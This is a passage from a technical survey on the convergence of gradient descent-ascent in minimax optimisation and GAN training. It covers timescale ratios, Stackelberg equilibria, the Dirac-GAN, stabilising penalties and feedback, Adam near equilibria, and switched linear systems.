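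| −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 | Stackelberg, not Nash | r > 1/4 |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | Stackelberg, not Nash | r > 1 |
| x²/4 + xy/2 + y²/8 | neither | r < 2 |

Jin and colleagues used the function −x² + 5xy − y² to separate the two kinds of equilibrium. At r = 1 the eigenvalues of M are purely imaginary, and Sim-GDA diverges however small the steps are. Alt-GDA converges with small equal steps. Its Jacobian has a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues with product 1 − 4α², so ρ = √(1 − 4α²) < 1.

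In the last row, f curves upward in y, so the maximising player is at a minimum of f in y and could gain by moving in either direction. GDA with equal steps still converges there. The point is an equilibrium if the maximising player commits first. Fiez and Ratliff constructed a four-variable quadratic that combines a pair of this kind with a Stackelberg pair. Its origin is not an equilibrium for either order of play, but it attracts GDA at r = 1 and stops doing so above r = 2.

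Jin and colleagues proved that for every fixed ratio r, some function has a Stackelberg equilibrium that does not attract GDA, and another has an attracting point that is not an equilibrium for either order of play. As r tends to infinity, however, the attracting points become exactly the Stackelberg equilibria, except possibly where A is singular.

This follows from the eigenvalues of −M. When r is very large, y stays close to its best response and x descends Φ, so one eigenvalue for each coordinate of x approaches an eigenvalue of C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ. The rest grow like r times the eigenvalues of A. All of them have positive real parts only if A and C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ are both positive definite, which is the definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff point out that this result had been known for decades in the theory of systems with fast and slow variables.

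An infinite ratio is useless in practice because x would never move, but Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite one suffices. If A and C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ are nonsingular at a stationary point, there is a finite r* such that the point attracts GDA at all r > r* if and only if it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove this by lowering r from infinity and looking for the value at which an eigenvalue of M reaches the imaginary axis. To detect it, they build from M a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums λᵢ + λⱼ. A conjugate pair on the imaginary axis sums to zero, so the determinant of the larger matrix is zero there. That determinant is a polynomial in r, and r* is its largest positive root, or zero if it has none.

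This r* is exact. Fiez and Ratliff also proved that if a point attracts GDA at r = 1 but is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, it becomes unstable for all r above some finite value. Their formula for that value may overestimate it. Both calculations require the second derivatives at the equilibrium, so neither can be used to choose r before training has found one.

### A ratio of order κ

Li and colleagues replaced the exact but unknown r* with a bound that depends only on the condition number. They assume that A, B and C all have norm at most L. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of A, and let μₓ be the smaller of L and the smallest eigenvalue of C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ. Then κ = L/μ is the condition number of the maximising player's problem, and κₓ = L/μₓ measures how shallow Φ is.

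Their main lemma locates the eigenvalues λ of M when r > κ:

- |λ| is at most 2rL, and the imaginary part is at most √r L in size.
- If λ is not real, its real part is at most −μ(r − κ)/2.
- If λ is real, it is at most −μₓ.

So every eigenvalue has a negative real part once r exceeds κ. The proof eliminates y, much as in the calculation of Φ. If λ is an eigenvalue and A + (λ/r)I is invertible, then the matrix

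H(λ) = C + λI + B(A + (λ/r)I)⁻¹Bᵀ

must be singular. At λ = 0 it is the curvature of Φ. Suppose λ is real and lies between −μₓ and 0. Since |λ| < L and r > κ, the matrix A + (λ/r)I is still positive definite, and because it is smaller than A, its inverse is larger than A⁻¹. H(λ) is then at least C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ + λI, which is positive definite. It cannot be singular, so no eigenvalue lies in that interval. For complex λ, Li and colleagues find a combination of the real and imaginary parts of H(λ) that is positive definite, which rules out singularity as well.

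The rate follows from these bounds. Take r ≥ 2κ, β = 1/(4L) and α = 1/(4rL). A real λ gives J an eigenvalue between 1/2 and 1 − 1/(4rκₓ). For a complex λ,

|1 + αλ|² ≤ (1 − 1/(16κ))² + 1/(32κ) ≤ 1 − 1/(16κ).

Together these give ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(16rκₓ). On a nonlinear problem, once training is close enough to the equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks at the rate 1 − c/(rκₓ) per step, where c is less than 1/16 to allow for the remainder. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of rκₓ log(1/ε) steps. This bound is best at r = 2κ, where it is of order κκₓ log(1/ε). Gradient descent on Φ, with an exact best response at every step, would need about as many steps, because the condition number of Φ can be as large as (κ + 1)κₓ. Replacing the 2 in r ≥ 2κ with any other fixed factor above 1 changes only the constant.

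No sharper analysis could improve the order of this rate. For the matching lower bound, Li and colleagues use

f = −Lx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2, with b² = μ(L + μₓ),

for which Φ = μₓx²/2. Here M has trace L − rμ and determinant rμμₓ. When μₓ is small, one eigenvalue is real and lies between −4μₓ and 0, so J has an eigenvalue of at least 1 − 1/(rκₓ). A start on the corresponding eigenvector, however close to the equilibrium, shrinks by no more than this factor at each step.

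The guarantee is weaker with noisy gradients. The analysis by Li and colleagues requires batches whose size grows like 1/ε², and about (rκₓ)³/ε² gradient evaluations in total. For exact quadratics, the exponent on rκₓ is 2 instead of 3, and they do not know whether the larger exponent is necessary in general.

### Why r must exceed κ

That some functions really need a ratio above κ follows from another quadratic of Li and colleagues:

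f = −μy²/2 + Lxy − Lx²/2.

Here C = −L, B = L and A = μ, so M has the rows (L, −L) and (rL, −rμ), and

trace M = L − rμ, det M = rL(L − μ).

For κ > 1 the determinant is positive, and the trace is negative exactly when r > L/μ = κ. At r = κ the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and below κ at least one has a positive real part, so in both cases Sim-GDA diverges for every α. The equilibrium itself is good, since Φ = L(κ − 1)x²/2 has a steep minimum at x = 0. The function is hard because −C = L and A = μ make −C/A as large as the assumptions allow.

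Take L = 10 and μ = 1, so that κ = 10. At r = 5 the trace is 5 and the determinant 450, which gives ρ² = 1 + 5α + 450α². That exceeds 1 for every positive α. At r = 20 the trace is −10 and the determinant 1800. With α = 1/800, and hence β = 1/40,

ρ² = 1 − 10/800 + 1800/800² ≈ 0.9903,

so ρ ≈ 0.995, and the error falls by a factor of ten in about 470 steps.

The threshold r > κ applies to sufficiently small steps. If β stays at 1/40, this function needs r > 12.25.

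Li and colleagues' choice of r = 2κ gives the best guarantee over all functions with the same constants, but training on some of them is faster with a different r. The table below compares the steep quadratic above, where Φ has curvature 90, with the lower-bound function, where Φ has curvature 0.1. Both have L = 10, μ = 1 and μₓ = 0.1, and β is 1/40 throughout.

| r | Steps per factor of ten, steep Φ | Steps per factor of ten, shallow Φ |
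|---|---|---|
| 5 | diverges | diverges |
| 20 | about 470 | about 9,000 |
| 100 | about 210 | about 83,000 |
| 1,000 | about 910 | about 910,000 |

Raising r from 20 to 100 more than halves the time on the steep function because it damps the oscillation. On the shallow function, x was already descending Φ slowly without oscillating, so a smaller step for x only slows it further. Ratios of order κ², used in the global proofs for nonconvex problems, therefore slow convergence mainly where Φ is shallow.

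Gradient descent-ascent can also converge on a particular function with a ratio below κ. Li and colleagues tested random quadratics with four variables on each side and κ = 100. A ratio far below 2κ converged faster than 2κ on one quadratic and diverged on another. The theorem concerns the worst function with a given κ, so it is compatible with their own successful GAN runs at r = 1.

### Where the linear test stops

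The eigenvalues carry no information about the size of the neighbourhood from which GDA converges. Consider

f = x²/2 − x⁴/(4a²) − y²/2.

For small steps, GDA converges to the origin if |x| starts below a and diverges if it starts above a. The Jacobian at the origin does not depend on a, so problems with a = 1 and a = 0.001 have identical eigenvalues and both pass the test. Fiez and Ratliff give a formula for a safe radius, but it depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes near the unknown equilibrium, and they note that the neighbourhood may be arbitrarily small. On small problems, one can sample starting points instead. Daskalakis and Panageas placed a Nash equilibrium at the origin of a ten-variable polynomial, and GDA reached it from 79.3% of 10,000 random starts in a box around it.

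Local theorems also assume that an equilibrium exists. Jin and colleagues proved that a smooth function on a bounded domain may have no local minimax point, strict or non-strict, in which case there is no such point to linearise around. Even when equilibria exist and r is large enough, GDA may settle into a limit cycle away from all of them. Fiez and Ratliff explicitly leave this possibility open.

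The function sin(x + y) is an example with degenerate second derivatives. Let t = x + y. Sim-GDA changes t by α(r − 1) cos t at each step. With r = 1, t never changes, and x and y drift apart forever at constant speed unless cos t = 0 at the start. With r slightly above 1 and small steps, t approaches a value where sin t = 1 from almost every start, and GDA converges to a point on a line of stationary points. Every point on this line has det M = 0, so J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and the linear test is inconclusive.

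At other points the test is conclusive, but GDA fails at a legitimate solution. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, study f = −x² + 2xy. With x = 0, f is zero for every y. If the minimising player moves to another x, the response y = x/2 brings f back to zero, so the move gains nothing. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, but A = 0, so it does not meet the strict conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium. Sim-GDA diverges at every ratio r because the trace of M is always 2. Zhang (2021), in *Understanding Minimax Optimization in Modern Machine Learning*, treated the instability of gradient methods near such points as a reason to look beyond the minimax formulation.

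Hu and Simchi-Levi changed the algorithm instead. They aim at *calm* local minimax points, at which the maximising player can restore the value of f by a response no larger than a constant times the minimising player's move. The origin of −x² + 2xy is calm with constant 1/2. Their method adds an auxiliary variable v that slowly follows y, and a term −s(y − v) that pulls y back towards v. In this example, the term supplies the curvature in y that f lacks. If x and v move much more slowly than y, y settles at v + 2x/s. Substituting this value gives a system in which x changes at the rate (2 − 4/s)x − 2v and v at the rate 2x. Its trace is 2 − 4/s and its determinant is 4, so it is stable for s < 2.

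Gradients alone are still not enough, because when A is singular the second derivatives cannot determine whether y is at a local maximum. Hu and Simchi-Levi therefore add a random trial to each step, which draws a nearby y and accepts it only if f rises by more than a margin that shrinks with the gradient. They tested this on x²/2 + xy plus a term in y that is very flat at zero but rises on both sides, so the origin is stationary but not a local maximum in y. In 30 runs started near the origin, their method approached the true solutions, while the same updates without the random trials approached the origin.

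The modified method converges locally to every calm local minimax point where the full matrix of second derivatives is nonsingular, even if A is singular. If the full matrix is nonsingular at every stationary point and at least one of these points is calm, the method also converges to a calm point with probability one from any nonstationary starting point. The proof of this global result relies on random restarts that eventually land near a solution, and it gives no bound on how long that takes. Convergence remains an open problem for points that are not calm and for points where the full matrix is singular, such as those of sin(x + y).

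## Simple GAN models and stabilising them by feedback

Researchers can't run the eigenvalue test on a large GAN until training has found an equilibrium. They have therefore applied it to GANs small enough to solve by hand, then used what they learned on large ones.

### The Dirac-GAN

The standard small example is the Dirac-GAN of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* The real data are a single point at 0. The generator has one parameter θ and always outputs the point θ. The discriminator has one parameter ψ and outputs D(u) = ψu, a straight line through the origin. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

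L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0).

Setting f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives the original GAN loss, where a positive D marks a point as generated. Setting f(t) = t gives the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which also limits how steep the discriminator can be.

With very small equal steps, GDA follows

dθ/dt = −f′(θψ) ψ, dψ/dt = f′(θψ) θ.

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. The Jacobian there has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0), so its eigenvalues solve λ² + f′(0)² = 0 and equal ±i f′(0). Near the equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN therefore behaves like the bilinear problem xy with coupling f′(0), which is 1/2 for the original loss.

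Even with the nonlinear terms, the exact trajectories are still circles, and Sim-GDA with step h multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h² f′(θψ)² at every step, from any starting point. For Alt-GDA with small steps, the eigenvalues have modulus 1, as they do for xy, so the linear test is inconclusive. In simulations of Alt-GDA, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

As on xy, a faster discriminator does not help. If θ is not 0, the discriminator can always gain by making its line steeper, so it has no best response. For the original loss, the primal function Φ equals −log 2 at every θ except 0, where it drops to −2 log 2. Because Φ is flat away from 0, even exact gradient descent on it would not move the generator.

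The cycling works like a pendulum. While θ is on one side of the data, the discriminator's slope ψ builds up and drives θ towards 0. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. At θ = 0, L has the same value for every ψ, so nothing in L returns ψ to 0. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have the same weakness. Natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all pixel arrays, and a discriminator can slope steeply at right angles to that surface without changing its output on any real image.

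### A penalty that acts as friction

One remedy is to charge the discriminator for its slope. The slope of D is ψ everywhere, so a penalty on its square turns the objective into

f(ψθ) + f(0) − γψ²/2.

The Jacobian now has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), −γ). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both have negative real parts for every γ > 0, so GDA converges locally with small enough steps. Eliminating ψ from the linearised equations leaves

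d²θ/dt² + γ dθ/dt + f′(0)² θ = 0,

the equation of a weight on a spring, with γ as the friction. Below γ = 2|f′(0)| the weight swings as it settles, and above that value it creeps back without swinging. For the original loss, f′(0) = 1/2 and this critical damping falls at γ = 1.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Time per factor of ten, in the long run | Limit on the Sim-GDA step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | never | no stable step |
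| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 46 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | about 5 | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 92 | 0.2 |

With γ = 1 and a step size of 2, the Jacobian of Sim-GDA squares to zero, so the linearised error vanishes in two steps. Convergence is slow if γ is either too large or too small. The penalty gives the discriminator a best response and gives Φ a curvature of f′(0)²/γ at the equilibrium. Increasing γ reduces this curvature.

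The same calculation applies to other remedies. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to real and generated points gives eigenvalues f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²). For the original loss, f″(0) = −1/4, so the noise acts like a penalty with γ = σ²/2. WGAN-GP, a popular method that penalises the discriminator for slopes different from 1, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, because it pushes the slope towards 1 and the slope at equilibrium is 0. Training with the altered generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended converges in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

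For networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties, each γ/2 times the average squared norm of D's gradient with respect to its input. R1 averages over real data and R2 over generated data. They proved that Sim-GDA and Alt-GDA with either penalty converge locally for small enough steps. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the equilibrium discriminator is zero in a neighbourhood of the data, and that f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0. It also requires a regularity condition on the set of equivalent equilibria, because many weight settings of a network compute the same function. It gives no bound on how close to the equilibrium training must start.

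In tests on four two-dimensional data sets with six architectures, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than unpenalised training and WGAN-GP. The difference was larger on images. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, unpenalised training soon collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while training with R1 stayed stable. R3GAN, a later image generator, uses both R1 and R2.

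### When the discriminator supplies its own friction

Some GANs need no penalty. A year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved local convergence of the unmodified continuous-time dynamics under conditions that the Dirac-GAN happens to break. With the generator's parameters listed first, the Jacobian at an equilibrium has the rows

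(0, −f′(0)Pᵀ) and (f′(0)P, −Q).

The first block is zero because a discriminator that outputs 0 everywhere gives all generators the same score. P measures how the average of ∇_ψD over generated samples changes with the generator's parameters. The friction is Q = −2f″(0)K, where K is the average of ∇_ψD ∇_ψDᵀ over the real data.

If Q is positive definite and P has full column rank, every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Let (a, b) be an eigenvector of length 1. The real part of its eigenvalue is −b*Qb, where b* is the conjugate transpose of b, because the coupling terms cancel. This is negative unless b = 0. If b = 0, the second row gives Pa = 0, so a = 0 because P has full column rank, but an eigenvector cannot be zero.

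Nagarajan and Kolter reach this structure through four assumptions:

- The generator matches the data at the equilibrium, and the discriminator is zero there.
- f″(0) < 0 and f′(0) ≠ 0.
- Any direction in which K or PᵀP has no curvature leads only to equivalent equilibria.
- Generators near the equilibrium produce samples on exactly the same set of points as the real data.

They call some of these fairly strong. The last is doubtful for images, because a small change in the generator shifts the thin surface on which its outputs lie. A relaxed version instead requires any discriminator near the equilibrium that is zero on the real data to be zero on slightly displaced samples too.

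In the Dirac-GAN, ∇_ψD at the data point equals the point's position, which is 0, so K = 0 and there is no friction. If the data point moves to c while the discriminator remains a line through the origin, the original loss has friction c²/2. At c = 1 the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.433i, and training converges without a penalty. The relaxed condition distinguishes the two cases because the discriminator is zero on the data only for ψ = 0 when c = 1, but for every ψ when c = 0. The Dirac-GAN is thus a special case, though Mescheder and colleagues' argument about thin surfaces is a reason to expect nearly frictionless directions in real GANs.

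For the WGAN f″ = 0, so Q vanishes wherever the data lie, and Nagarajan and Kolter gave examples in which training cycles forever. Their remedy adds damping to the generator instead of the discriminator. The generator minimises an extra term, η times the squared gradient of the objective with respect to the discriminator's parameters, which in the Dirac-GAN gives θ a curvature of 2ηf′(0)². Training is then locally stable for any η with the WGAN loss and for small enough η with the original loss. On a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, where ordinary GAN training is known to cover only some of them, the modified updates quickly spread samples over all eight.

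### Kernel width and step size

A discriminator with one parameter cannot be used to study how a discriminator's flexibility affects stability. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a kernel function, a flexible model that approximates very wide networks. The kernel's width σ is the distance over which the discriminator's output can change appreciably. The real data are isolated points, the generator moves its own points freely, and the training objective penalises the discriminator by γ/2 times its squared norm.

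Suppose that one generated point sits near one real point and that both carry probability p. The eigenvalues of Sim-GDA are then 1 − βγ and 1 − βν, with

ν = γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − p²/(rσ²)).

This is the Dirac-GAN formula with a coupling of p/(σ√r) in place of f′(0). A narrow kernel produces steep slopes and couples the players strongly. Training is locally stable exactly when

β < 2/γ and α < γσ²/p²,

so halving the kernel width cuts the generator's largest stable step to a quarter. With γ = 0.1 and p = 1, that step is 0.1 at σ = 1 and only 0.001 at σ = 0.1.

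When the real point has more mass than the generated one, a narrower kernel can also speed up convergence, but only up to a limit. With small equal steps and masses of 1 and 0.8, narrowing the kernel below σ = 0.4/γ no longer helps, because the discriminator's decay factor 1 − βγ then determines the convergence rate. If several generated points gather at one real point and their combined mass exceeds its mass, the equilibrium is unstable, which is desirable because the surplus mass should move elsewhere. In simulations with steps of 0.001 that started close to the target, Becker and colleagues measured convergence rates close to those predicted. Their model, however, has no generator network and ignores interactions between distant points.

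### Training as a control loop

Control engineers face the same problem whenever a machine oscillates, and their usual cure is to measure the output and feed it back with a minus sign. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory*, applied this to the Dirac-GAN with the WGAN loss. They put the data point at c and let a positive D mean "real", so that

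dψ/dt = c − θ, dθ/dt = ψ.

They treat c as the input to a system with outputs ψ and θ. The Laplace transform replaces each function of time h(t) by the integral of h(t)e⁻ˢᵗ over t ≥ 0. If the system starts at zero, differentiation becomes multiplication by s. With hats for the transforms,

sψ̂ = ĉ − θ̂, sθ̂ = ψ̂.

Solving for ψ̂ gives ψ̂ = T(s)ĉ with T(s) = s/(s² + 1). The roots of the denominator, called poles, are ±i, and they are also the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Poles with negative real parts would make the solution decay, but these are imaginary, so it oscillates.

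The controller then subtracts γψ from the discriminator's input. Feedback of this kind changes T into T/(1 + γT), which is

s/(s² + γs + 1).

For γ > 0 both poles have negative real parts. In the time domain the discriminator follows dψ/dt = c − θ − γψ. The feedback term −γψ is zero at the equilibrium, where ψ = 0, so it does not move the equilibrium. On the Dirac-GAN with f′(0) = 1, this feedback is the same as the zero-centred gradient penalty, so the control-theoretic derivation gives a method that already existed.

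The two methods differ on networks, where R1 penalises the discriminator's slope and Xu and colleagues penalise its output. They treat the output at each possible input u as a separate signal and subtract γD(u) from its rate of change, which corresponds to a penalty of γ/2 times the integral of D² over all inputs. Because most pixel arrays are meaningless, they estimate the penalty on stored real and generated images, keeping 100 batches' worth.

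In the original Dirac-GAN, a slope penalty damps the linearised dynamics near the equilibrium, but a penalty on outputs at the sample points does not, because the data are at 0 and D(0) = 0 for every ψ. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem for networks is local and requires small steps and a large enough γ.

Their experiments compared image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the gap between the feature statistics of real and generated images. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10 they reported:

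| Penalty | FID, WGAN loss | FID, original loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.21 | 28.51 |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | 30.43 | 28.39 |
| Squared output, γ = 5 | 21.46 | 21.52 |

These were strong results for 2020. The new penalty was also faster to compute, because it needs no gradient of a gradient. On face images, training ran at about 8 iterations per second, compared with 4 for the gradient penalty. But the table gives the best value reached at any time in training, which is a poor measure of stability. With the original loss, the unpenalised GAN did practically as well before its training diverged as the GAN with the gradient penalty.

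### Stabilising with noise

Feedback can also be random. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller*, add noise whose strength grows with the distance from the equilibrium. If X is the displacement from the equilibrium and F(X) the training dynamics, the controlled system is

dX = F(X) dt + ν₁ X dB₁ + ν₂ |X|^q X dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The noise vanishes at X = 0, so the equilibrium survives.

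It may seem odd that noise should calm anything. But a random gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original distance, and the shortfalls add up. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such equations, gives the average drift of log|X| as

X·F(X)/|X|² − ν₁²/2 − ν₂²|X|^(2q)/2.

For the Dirac-GAN with the WGAN loss, the uncontrolled motion is circular and the first term is zero, so any ν₁ > 0 makes almost every path converge exponentially from any starting point. This guarantee doesn't extend to the mean squared distance, which grows with the first noise term alone because rare paths move very far away.

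Luo and colleagues proved global exponential convergence for Dirac-GANs with a wide range of losses. This is a stronger guarantee than the local theorems above, but it covers only two parameters in continuous time. It requires q > 1 and ν₁²/2 greater than a constant. When c ≥ 0, that constant is at least 1/2, so ν₁ must exceed 1. None of their reported Dirac-GAN runs met that condition. With ν₁ = 0.1 and ν₂ = 0.01, training still converged within 700 iterations, but with ν₁ = 0.001, most settings had not converged after 100,000.

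For neural networks, they add random multiples of D² and D⁴ to both players' objectives, but have no convergence theorem for this case. They tested this on StyleGAN2-ADA, a leading image generator of 2020, for seven days per run. The best of nine noise settings lowered the FID from 3.32 to 2.94 on CIFAR-10, from 18.16 to 5.34 on bedroom photographs and from 7.75 to 5.17 on large face images. Fluctuations during the last day also shrank, from 0.16 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Some settings did worse than the baseline, with one reaching an FID of 3.56 on CIFAR-10. They report the spread within a run but not between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gains is due to chance.

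### Adam near an equilibrium

Most GAN training uses the optimiser Adam rather than plain GDA or these controllers. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, with memory β₁ (momentum), and another of the squared gradient, with memory β₂. Each step moves the parameter by h times the first average divided by √(second average + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

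Momentum speeds up ordinary minimisation, but in a GAN it delays the feedback. Xu and colleagues showed this for the Dirac-GAN with the WGAN loss. Adding momentum to the discriminator changes the denominator of the transfer function to s³ + τs² + 1, which has a root with a positive real part for every decay rate τ > 0. The oscillation, which has constant amplitude without momentum, therefore grows.

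Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, worked out the local behaviour of Adam itself when both players use it simultaneously. Close to an equilibrium the gradients vanish, the denominator tends to √ε, and Adam reduces to GDA with momentum and a step of h/√ε. Hence β₂ has no effect on local convergence. They approximate Adam by a differential equation whose Jacobian is a polynomial in M, the Jacobian of continuous-time GDA at r = 1:

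(M − kM²)/√ε, with k = h(1 + β₁) / (2√ε(1 − β₁)).

Apart from the factor 1/√ε, the real part of an eigenvalue −a + bi of M becomes −a + k(b² − a²). If rotation dominates, so that |b| > a, a larger k moves the eigenvalue towards instability, and k increases with both h and β₁.

For the actual discrete algorithm, Feng and colleagues proved that Adam converges locally exactly when, for every eigenvalue,

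h < 2√ε (1 − β₁²) a / [(1 + β₁²)(a² + b²) + 2β₁(b² − a²)].

The theorem assumes a local Nash equilibrium at which at least one eigenvalue is mainly rotational. At β₁ = 0 it gives the limit for Sim-GDA multiplied by √ε. On the Dirac-GAN with the original loss and γ = 0.1, the limit on h/√ε is 0.4 without momentum, 0.021 at β₁ = 0.9, and 1.11 at β₁ = −0.5. The higher limit with negative momentum agrees with the benefit that Gidel and colleagues had reported for simpler methods. On bilinear problems a = 0, and Adam diverges whatever its parameters.

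A larger ε also widens the stable range, though most users leave this constant unchanged. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a typical GAN step of h = 0.0002, the effective step near an equilibrium is 2, which is much too long for many problems. However, the local theory applies only once gradients are well below √ε, here 0.0001, and gradients in practice are usually far larger.

Away from the equilibrium β₂ does matter. Feng and colleagues' differential equation contains a term through which each player tends to increase the other's gradient, in proportion to

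(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂).

A small β₁ and a large β₂ make this factor smaller or negative, and so should keep training in flatter regions, the reverse of their known effect in minimisation. The argument is heuristic and assumes that the coupling between the players outweighs their own curvature. GAN runs with two architectures on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10 supported the argument. Runs with low β₁ and high β₂ had smaller gradients and tended to produce better images. However, the runs used random batches, while the analysis leaves out gradient noise, and the differential equation describes training less accurately when β₁ is very small.

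## Changing step sizes and time-varying linear systems

The eigenvalue calculations so far assume that every step applies the same matrix. Real training rarely does. Learning rates warm up and decay, and the second derivatives of f change as the parameters move. On a quadratic problem with step sizes α(k) and β(k), Sim-GDA becomes

z(k+1) = M(k) z(k),

where M(k) is the update matrix from the quadratic calculations, now with the step sizes of step k. This is a linear time-varying (LTV) system. After k steps,

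z(k) = M(k−1) ⋯ M(1) M(0) z(0),

so convergence depends on long products of different matrices.

Alt-GDA is also an LTV system if each player's move counts as a separate step. On f = xy, the x move multiplies (x, y) by the matrix with rows (1, −α) and (0, 1), and the y move multiplies it by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (β, 1). Repeating either move makes one variable grow linearly, but alternating them keeps both variables bounded when αβ < 4.

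Linearising a nonlinear system around a moving trajectory instead of a fixed point also gives an LTV system, as Vrabel (2019) points out in *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems*. If two training runs start close together, the difference d(k) between them approximately follows d(k+1) = J(k) d(k), where J(k) is the Jacobian of the update at the k-th point of the first run. If the products of these Jacobians shrink to zero, nearby runs approach each other, but they may converge to a cycle rather than an equilibrium.

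### Why single-step eigenvalues mislead

Let P be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both P and its transpose have spectral radius 0.5, so repeating either one sends every starting point to zero. But PPᵀ has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) and spectral radius about 4.49. Applying P and Pᵀ in turn to (0, 1) gives (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.125). Repeating either matrix stretches some vectors before shrinking them, but here each switch comes before the shrinking begins.

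GDA can fail in the same way on f = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2. The step sizes α ≈ 0.005 and β ≈ 1.995 bring Sim-GDA to the equilibrium in two steps, and so does exchanging the two values. But if training switches between these two settings at every step, the matrix for each pair of steps has an eigenvalue of −400.

Even if every step's matrix has ρ above 1, the iteration can still converge when the matrix changes between steps. Shugart and Altschuler consider the matrix with rows (1, −ε) and (−ε, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). Each has ρ = 1 + ε, so repeating either one diverges from almost every start. The first matrix multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 1 − ε and vectors along (1, −1) by 1 + ε, and the second does the reverse. Their product is therefore (1 − ε²) times the identity, which shrinks every vector when ε is small.

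### The joint spectral radius and Lyapunov functions

The joint spectral radius (JSR) of a set of matrices measures the fastest growth that any order of multiplication can produce. It is the limit, as k grows, of

max ‖M₁M₂ ⋯ Mₖ‖^(1/k),

where the maximum runs over all products of k matrices from the set, with repetition. Rota and Strang introduced it in 1960, according to *Polynomial Norms* (2017). Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower spectral radius. Kozyakin (2017), in *Minimax joint spectral radius and stabilizability of discrete-time linear switching control systems*, explains the use of each: a JSR below 1 means that every order converges, and a lower spectral radius below 1 means that some order does.

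| Pair of matrices | ρ of each | JSR | Lower spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Pᵀ | 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.5 |
| The two GDA settings with steps 0.005 and 1.995 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Shugart and Altschuler's pair | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | √(1 − ε²) |

The JSR matters when the order is unknown, and the lower spectral radius when someone can design the schedule.

A common Lyapunov function proves convergence for every order in which the matrices are applied. If every matrix in the set shrinks the same norm by at least a fixed factor, that norm goes to zero under any sequence of them. Conversely, *Data-driven stability analysis of switched affine systems* (2021) quotes a theorem that such a norm exists whenever the JSR of a bounded set is below 1. For x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, the Euclidean norm is enough when both players use the same step size η. Each step multiplies it by √(1 − 2η + 101η²), which is at most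 0.9993 for η between 0.001 and 0.019, so GDA converges however η varies within that range.

When the order of the matrices is known, the Lyapunov function may change from step to step. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) gives the condition for quadratic functions zᵀP(k)z. The matrices P(k) must stay between two positive multiples of the identity, and the function's value must fall at every step by at least a fixed multiple of ‖z‖². Shugart and Altschuler's pair has no common Lyapunov function, since each matrix diverges when repeated, but it has a periodic one when the matrices alternate. For ε = 0.5, one such function is p² + q² before the first matrix acts and 3p² + q²/3 before the second, where p and q are the components of z along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its value falls by exactly a quarter at every step.

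### Slow variation

The system converges if every matrix is stable and the schedule changes slowly enough. Desoer (1970), in *Slowly varying discrete system xi+1=Aixi*, proved exponential convergence when the eigenvalues of all the matrices lie in a disc of radius below 1 and the matrices change more slowly than an explicit limit. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) restates a later version by Kreisselmeier, which replaces the eigenvalue condition with the bound ‖M(k)ⁱ‖ ≤ γλⁱ for all k and i, with the same γ and λ < 1 throughout. This version also requires the total change in the matrices over any n consecutive steps to be at most a constant times √n. The LTV system then converges at any exponential rate slower than λ.

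For GDA near a stable equilibrium, this covers a learning rate that moves gradually between two safe values, or a wide network whose kernel drifts slowly. It does not cover a learning rate that decays to zero, because M(k) then approaches the identity and no single λ below 1 works. *Sufficient Stability Bounds for Slowly Varying Discrete-Time Recursive Linear Filters* calls limits like Desoer's very restrictive for adaptive signal filters. But Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, show by counterexample that stability hypotheses of this kind are necessary.

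### No ordinary schedule converges on bilinear problems

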